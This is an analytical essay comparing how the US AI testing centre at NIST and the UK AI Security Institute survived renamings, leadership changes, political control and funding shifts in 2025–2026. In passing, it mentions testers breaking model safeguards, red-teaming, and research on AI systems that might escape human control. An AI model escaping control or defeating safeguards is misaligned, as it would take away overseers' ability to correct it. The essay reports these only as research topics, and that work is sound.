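The center got its third name through a government-wide order that had little to do with the center itself. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications where the law allowed it, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The next day, NIST updated its general page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the Pentagon's AI office was renamed too. The order did not change existing contracts. This second renaming is therefore poor evidence that the center was easy to redirect.

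The reports about who directs the center matter more. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site *The Information* that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, the White House began to influence the center at about the time Burns was removed, and Lutnick consented even though his department was losing control. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce.

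AP reported in November that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect people still working there. The arrangement AP described may be the October one or a looser one that replaced it. Formally, the center still belonged to NIST, and NIST's director was still its acting head.

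Critics told AP that political appointees might soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president might bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to criticize them publicly.

### What stayed the same

The center kept testing models throughout. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July 2026 that it was doing so in much the same way as it had under Biden. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force, though the center had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the president's plan.

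According to NIST's presentation, these agreements give the center access to models before and after release and a confidential way to share results. They also waive the companies' normal terms of service so testers can try to break the models' safeguards. In March 2026 the center was still assessing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It also worked with outside groups such as the research organizations METR and RAND. It chaired a taskforce on national security testing, with members from the NSA and the defense, energy and homeland security departments.

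The later ban on meetings with other agencies must have hampered that taskforce. Yet NIST's website still lists coordinating with those agencies among the center's tasks. The list shows what the center is permitted to do in principle, and the White House changed what it could do in practice without editing the list.

The center's testing also had limited effect on government decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The center appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Senior figures such as the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had much more influence. The center's scientists could therefore keep their methods and standards while the government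 made decisions without them.

The number of original staff who remained is less clear. Transformer still described Christiano as head of AI safety in July 2026, but in August Gold called him "previously" the center's senior technical adviser. He may have left in the meantime, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. AP mentioned departures but didn't say how many.

### What NIST gave the institute

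If an old agency could pass its culture on to a new one, the institute should have benefited from NIST's. NIST has had 18 directors since 1901, counting Raman (NIST, 2026), or about one every seven years. It had taken measurements and written standards under presidents of both parties.

The institute shared NIST's way of working. It relied on voluntary agreements and standards rather than regulation, and by early 2024 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help. Lutnick, the new principal, admired this light-touch approach. It probably helped the institute survive the change of government, because a body that could give companies orders would have been a more tempting target. But this protection came from Lutnick's approval and didn't require anyone to resist him.

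Frazier pointed out that NIST carries out policies that other people set. Trump assigned it work on AI standards in 2019, and Biden later gave it a large role in the chip programme. People who take pride in serving whoever is in office are unlikely to teach a new unit to defy a president. NIST's response to the AI Action Plan is consistent with this. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, and in March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its forthcoming products.

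NIST was also in no position to defend anyone, because it had no permanent director from the start of 2025, when Laurie Locascio left, until Raman took office on 30 June 2026. In June 2025 the acting director, Burkhardt (2025), listed in *NIST Announcements* seven leadership changes at the agency, six of them acting appointments. An acting head who expects to be replaced has little reason to fight a cabinet secretary over a unit of a few dozen people.

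Only Congress can abolish NIST, so the institute's staff still had a secure place in the government after Biden's order was revoked. But a secretary can rename or reorganize a unit inside a department without asking Congress, unless a statute says otherwise. NIST could keep the institute in existence but could not protect its name, its director or its reports.

### Youth and its rivals

The institute's youth clearly mattered only in the February 2025 plan, because so many of its staff were on probation. Most of the threatened cuts apparently never happened. Anyone who was then on a one-year probation and stayed in the same post had finished it by February 2026. The most intrusive measures came after that, when the center was between two and a half and three years old. If each added year had brought more protection, the pressure should have eased. But agencies seem most likely to close at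 some age beyond three years, so this case can't show how a much older agency would have fared.

The table gives rough judgments on what two kinds of protection might have changed at each step.

| Event | If most staff had served for ten years | If a detailed statute had protected the center |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to dismiss probationers, February 2025 | Most would have been off the list | Little difference, as the CHIPS programme shows |
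| First renaming, June 2025 | No difference | Congress could have fixed the name and the tasks |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | No difference | Perhaps a fixed term or required qualifications |
| Pause in public reports, June 2026 | More internal argument, and perhaps more leaks | A duty to publish, with exceptions for secrets |
| Reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Perhaps some foot-dragging | A named official in charge |

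In most rows, a statute would have protected the center more than experience would have, but only if Congress had written it with these events in mind. Transformer argued that putting the center's role into law would make it hard for a hostile administration to eliminate it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill under discussion in mid-2026, would do this and raise the budget to $20 million. A law that only required the center to exist would probably not have helped much, since USAID was dismantled despite having a statute.

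The center's small budget and staff made each change easier to carry out. Moving three officials takes away about a tenth of a staff of 30, and probably more than a tenth of its experience. A larger budget might have given the center enough people to carry on without them, but it would not have stopped the White House from choosing the director. Because directors were easy to replace, the center was easier to steer. Each new director had to learn the job and had no time to build support, so nobody could spend years defending the center as Hoover had defended the FBI.

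The center had supporters, which young agencies supposedly lack. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen it a week before the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the center's reports had been paused. Budd, Khanna and Obernolte wanted it to do more, and some lawmakers were discussing a budget of $100 million. These supporters could write letters and draft bills, but by November 2026 the center had neither a permanent director nor a law establishing it.

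Frazier's explanation, that a new president was bound to weaken an institute built for his predecessor's policy, fits early 2025 well but the following year less well, because the administration began to want more testing. By then officials were competing to control a subject they had come to regard as important, and the center was an obstacle to some of them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with three of the largest AI companies. By the second week of June it was under orders to pause its public reports, though its age, staff and habits had hardly changed in those five weeks.

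## What happened to the UK AI safety institute

New American officials generally gain stronger protection against dismissal once they complete probation. Researchers who answered the British institute's adverts in 2024 couldn't expect the same, because their contracts were due to end after one or two years. If short tenure makes an agency easy to redirect, the British institute should have been at least as vulnerable as the American one. But by late 2026 it was due to receive more money, and the prime minister was asking it to publish its warnings.

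### Short contracts and exception appointments

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute was advertising for a research scientist at £85,000 to £135,000 a year, on a 12 to 24 month contract listed as "Temporary (not fair and open)". A second advert offered a senior research scientist the same length and type of contract, with pay starting at £105,000. Existing civil servants could join only on loan from their departments, so they would normally go back afterwards.

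"Not fair and open" is the civil service's label for an exception appointment, which a department makes without full open competition and normally for a fixed period. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, approve an exception if the needs of the civil service justify it or if the appointment is part of a government employment initiative.

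The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) sets out the case for recruitment exceptions made by DSIT, the institute's parent department. The institute had to start work quickly on an urgent goal, and it needed technical skills that the rest of government didn't have. The people it wanted were also used to going from application to first day in about a week. The institute's own process is unlikely to have been that fast, since the 2024 adverts listed up to six stages, including a coding test and a take-home exercise.

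The Commission and the institute then piloted "class approvals", which covered a type of role rather than a named person. The institute could hire a small number of people for these roles if it followed agreed steps, including technical and behavioural interviews. It reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that it was meeting the conditions and later expanded the pilot. The Commission also raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

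As a safeguard, the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. These are senior posts, so outsiders probably learn little from them about how ordinary researchers were hired. The Commission and the institute both had reason to present the pilot as a success, and their account doesn't include the number of people hired.

The claim that the institute ran on short-term contracts is therefore right about the research posts it advertised in 2024. It may be wrong about the policy and operations staff, and the length of a contract doesn't show how long a person stayed. If a researcher started on 1 November 2024, a 12-month contract would have ended before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and a 24-month contract would have ended a month before he read out the institute's warning to Parliament. Anyone from that intake who was still there by then had a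 renewed contract or a new post. A hostile minister could have let these researchers' contracts end instead of dismissing them.

The AI Security Institute was recruiting differently by 2026. *Director AISI*, an advert from that June, invited applications through open competition. The institute expected the new director to agree to stay for three years, but this was not a term of the contract. *Workstream Lead*, an advert for heads of research teams, also used open competition but did not state how long the job would last. *Expression of Interest*, an August advert for technical staff, distinguished direct employees from people on secondment and also gave no length.

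These adverts suggest that the institute had begun to hire its leaders more like an ordinary part of the civil service. The jobs may still have been temporary, since a department can hold an open competition for a fixed-term post. The share of the 2024 recruits whose contracts the institute renewed would be much better evidence.

Pay is a less obvious weakness. In August 2026 a researcher at the institute's Level 6 earned £125,000 to £135,000, of which 40 to 45 percent was a "technical allowance" on top of a civil service salary. These jobs are outside the government's usual pay framework for technologists. If a government stopped paying the allowance, the institute might lose many researchers without firing anyone, because they could earn far more at an AI company.

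### What could carry a culture despite short terms

The 2024 adverts asked for people with "a sense of mission, urgency, and responsibility for success". In Wilson's account, an agency's sense of mission grows out of its work, but the institute wanted applicants who already had one and asked them to explain in writing why they wanted to join. Like DARPA, it seems to have relied on choosing people who would fit, because it had little time to train them.

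The institute's staff already included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, start-ups and the government, and machine-learning professors from Oxford and Cambridge. By June 2026 it had about 200 employees, more than 100 of them technical. Staff would have brought professional norms with them, though these might make them more loyal to their field than to the institute.

Some of what departing researchers knew is now recorded in the institute's published research agenda and in Inspect, its publicly available software for testing AI models. Their replacements can use Inspect to run the same tests. Ministers could rewrite the agenda fairly easily, but they couldn't stop researchers around the world who already have Inspect from using it.

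Money also helps, because an institute that can replace people who leave can keep a team going beyond any member's contract. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year, with long-term commitments and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. According to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which probably covers several years, since it is more than three times the annual budget. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

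### Leaders who left, and where they went

Long service by the institute's leaders explains much less. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had worked in the prime minister's private office and on the government's COVID strategy. He had left the institute, but in August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, and his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists the institute among his responsibilities. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, an article on the news site THE AI, reports that he became chair of the international network of AI safety institutes, a post left vacant when Elizabeth Kelly resigned from the American institute. The article gives the wrong month for the Paris AI summit, so its other details may also be unreliable.

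That autumn Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director. He returned to GCHQ after less than a year. The search for a permanent director began under Keir Starmer and ended under Burnham with the appointment of Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser and entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also reported that Nate Burnikell, a civil servant from DSIT, would become chief strategy officer.

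The technical leadership changed too. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had previously led OpenAI's governance team. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that in August 2025 she also became Starmer's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Geoffrey Irving was still chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the AI Security Institute's careers page listed him as a former chief scientist. The page also listed Yarin Gal, who had led the foundational research in 2024, as a former research director.

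Within about three years of the institute's founding, Ilott, Leung, Irving and Gal had all left the posts in which they built it up. In August 2026, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would lead the AI Taskforce in Burnham's new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Leung was to advise the taskforce on security. Ian Hogarth was still the institute's chair in July 2026.

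The institute's founders could therefore explain its work to a new prime minister from inside his own office, which is useful while he trusts them. But when a prime minister leaves, his advisers often leave too and the taskforces near him are often disbanded, so this continuity is less durable than what Kaufman found among rangers who expected to spend their careers in the Forest Service.

### The work before and after the renaming

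The table compares the research streams in the 2024 adverts with the areas and teams the institute listed in 2026, after ministers dropped bias and freedom of speech and added criminal misuse.

| Research stream in August 2024 | Closest work in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | A chem-bio team | Little |
| Cyber misuse | Cyber misuse, with a team that also covers autonomous systems | Little in the subject |
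| Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards, and a red team that attacks models to find weaknesses | Little |
| Autonomous systems that might escape control | Autonomy, and a separate area called control | More prominent |
| Rethinking alignment | Alignment, with large outside grants | Much larger |
| Societal impacts, including trust in information, wellbeing and unequal outcomes | Human influence and societal resilience | Persuasion remains, but the list no longer mentions unequal outcomes |
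| Explainability and accountability | No separate area listed | Perhaps absorbed into other work |
| None | Crimes such as fraud | New |

The 2026 list gives only examples, so researchers may still have been working on topics it leaves out. The institute's website is also slow to be updated. In November 2026 the careers page still placed the institute in DSIT, four months after it had left the department. Vacancies are a useful check, because a team that is hiring presumably still exists. In October the AI Security Institute was recruiting for its chem-bio, alignment, human influence and red teams.

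Commentators saw a bigger change than the table shows. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* treated Beaumont's appointment as apparent confirmation of a focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a step toward security and defence and "away from safety". Whether that is right depends on what "safety" means. The institute did move away from work on harms such as biased models treating job applicants unfairly, but it did more work on the danger that people lose control of AI systems. By June 2026, its Alignment Project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams studying how to make AI systems behave as intended.

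Societal impacts looked like the research stream most at risk in February 2025, yet in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's front page featured a study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. Ministers probably accepted this work because AI systems that can change people's minds on a large scale are easy to describe as a security problem. Staff might instead have protected the subject by giving it a name that ministers preferred, which would be a mild form of resistance, but they would be unlikely to feature work on the front page if they were trying to hide it.

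The institute also kept publishing on other subjects. It released what it called the first government assessment of trends in frontier AI, which found that models had passed expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cyber tasks. It also compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In cyber tests, recent Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

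Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. The description is fairly accurate, because most researchers could continue the work they had joined to do, although directors tend to describe any change of direction this way.

### The two institutes on the scale of redirection

The British institute has been through the milder steps on the scale, plus a formal change of department that its American counterpart has avoided.

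| Step | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| New name | February 2025 | June 2025 and September 2026 |
| New leaders | An interim director in 2025 and a permanent one in 2026 | One choice replaced within days, a director who left after three months, then an acting head |
| New tasks | Criminal misuse added, and bias and freedom of speech dropped | Competition with China added, and content authentication dropped |
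| New reporting line | Moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 | Still in NIST, but the White House reportedly took informal control |
| Withheld publications | The prime minister asked for publication of a warning | Officials ordered a pause in public reports in June 2026 |
| Removal of staff | Grew to about 200 people by June 2026 | Officials planned large cuts in 2025 but apparently made few |
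| Abolition | No, though its parent department went | No |

The new reporting line brought the British institute closer to the prime minister, although it could have been the most disruptive of the British changes. According to the Cabinet Office, responsibility for AI strategy moved there at the same time. The American institute also came under closer central control, but it lost much of its public voice. The same step on the scale can therefore help one agency and weaken another.

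Ministers kept giving the institute new tasks after the move. On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that it would help develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. Burnham later asked it for proposals on international standards and offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Researchers who already tested AI agents and worked with foreign governments had little reason to object to the new work.

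### Why the two institutes diverged

The British and American bodies began within days of each other. When American officials ordered the pause in public reports in June 2026, both were about two years and seven months old, and the British one was advertising for a director to lead its "next phase of growth". Something other than age must explain why one was expanding while the other had to stop publishing. Age might still offer some protection, since both might have been harder to redirect at fifty years old.

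The most likely cause is what each government wanted. Peter Kyle wanted a modest adjustment in 2025, and Burnham wanted the institute's help with what he called a "dangerous tipping point". The Trump administration began by revoking the order that the American institute had served. By 2026 it also wanted more testing, though not necessarily by the institute. Several offices wanted to run the tests, and some officials wanted the results kept secret.

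The two bodies also have different budgets, and a larger budget makes an agency better able to absorb the loss of staff. Losing three senior officials would take a tenth of the American centre's staff but only 1.5 percent of the British institute's. However, ministers set the institute's budget, so its £66 million a year partly reflects how much they wanted it in the first place.

British civil service rules may have given the institute some independent protection. Ministers could not simply fill it with allies, because appointments normally require open competition and exceptions need the Civil Service Commission's approval. The White House replaced Collin Burns within days of his selection to run the American centre. A British government would find it harder to do the same to a director who had won an open competition. However, the rules put few limits on what ministers can do with an institute's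 budget or tasks.

Continuity among the leaders also helped, and it was partly a result of political support. Ilott could oversee the institute from DSIT because his superiors promoted him, and Leung could speak for it inside Downing Street because Starmer chose her as an adviser.

Two institutes are too few to separate these causes, particularly since the government's attitude affected all the others. The best evidence that the attitude came first is how Burnham treated the other policies and bodies he inherited. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that he scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme that week, and he also broke up DSIT. Burnham evidently shared the tendency that James and colleagues found among British ministers to end what their predecessors had created, so the institute probably survived because he had a use for it.

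### Pressure from Washington

The most serious recent threat to the British institute's work came from the US government, which has no authority over it. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

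Accounts differ on how much access the institute lost. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access to such models for all testers outside the United States, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

Either way, the episode showed that neither British law nor staff culture could guarantee the institute access to the advanced models that it is its critical task to test. It gets them before release through voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American. Narayan attributed the restored access to conversations between the two governments, so the institute depended on its own ministers to defend it. He also warned that a country relying on other people's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

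### No hostile government yet

Someone who believes that age and culture protect agencies can object that the British institute hasn't been tested, because none of the three prime ministers it has worked under, from two parties, tried to stop its main work. Rishi Sunak founded it, Starmer renamed it and narrowed its focus, and Burnham gave it a bigger role. Its record shows that a young agency can prosper under successive governments that want it, but not whether its staff would resist a government that didn't, or whether they would succeed.

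This objection is sound, and the November 2026 warning illustrates it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might not be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. But Burnham asked for the letter to be published. The institute would have been in a very different position if its directors had written the same letter to a prime minister who preferred not to hear it.

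Such a prime minister could leave fixed-term contracts to expire, end the technical allowance, cut the budget or move the institute to a department with no interest in it. He wouldn't need Parliament to change the law, because no statute sets out what the institute must do. The researchers could argue, and some would probably speak publicly, since they have good prospects elsewhere. But many would also find it easy to leave, and a minister who wanted less testing wouldn't need to replace them.
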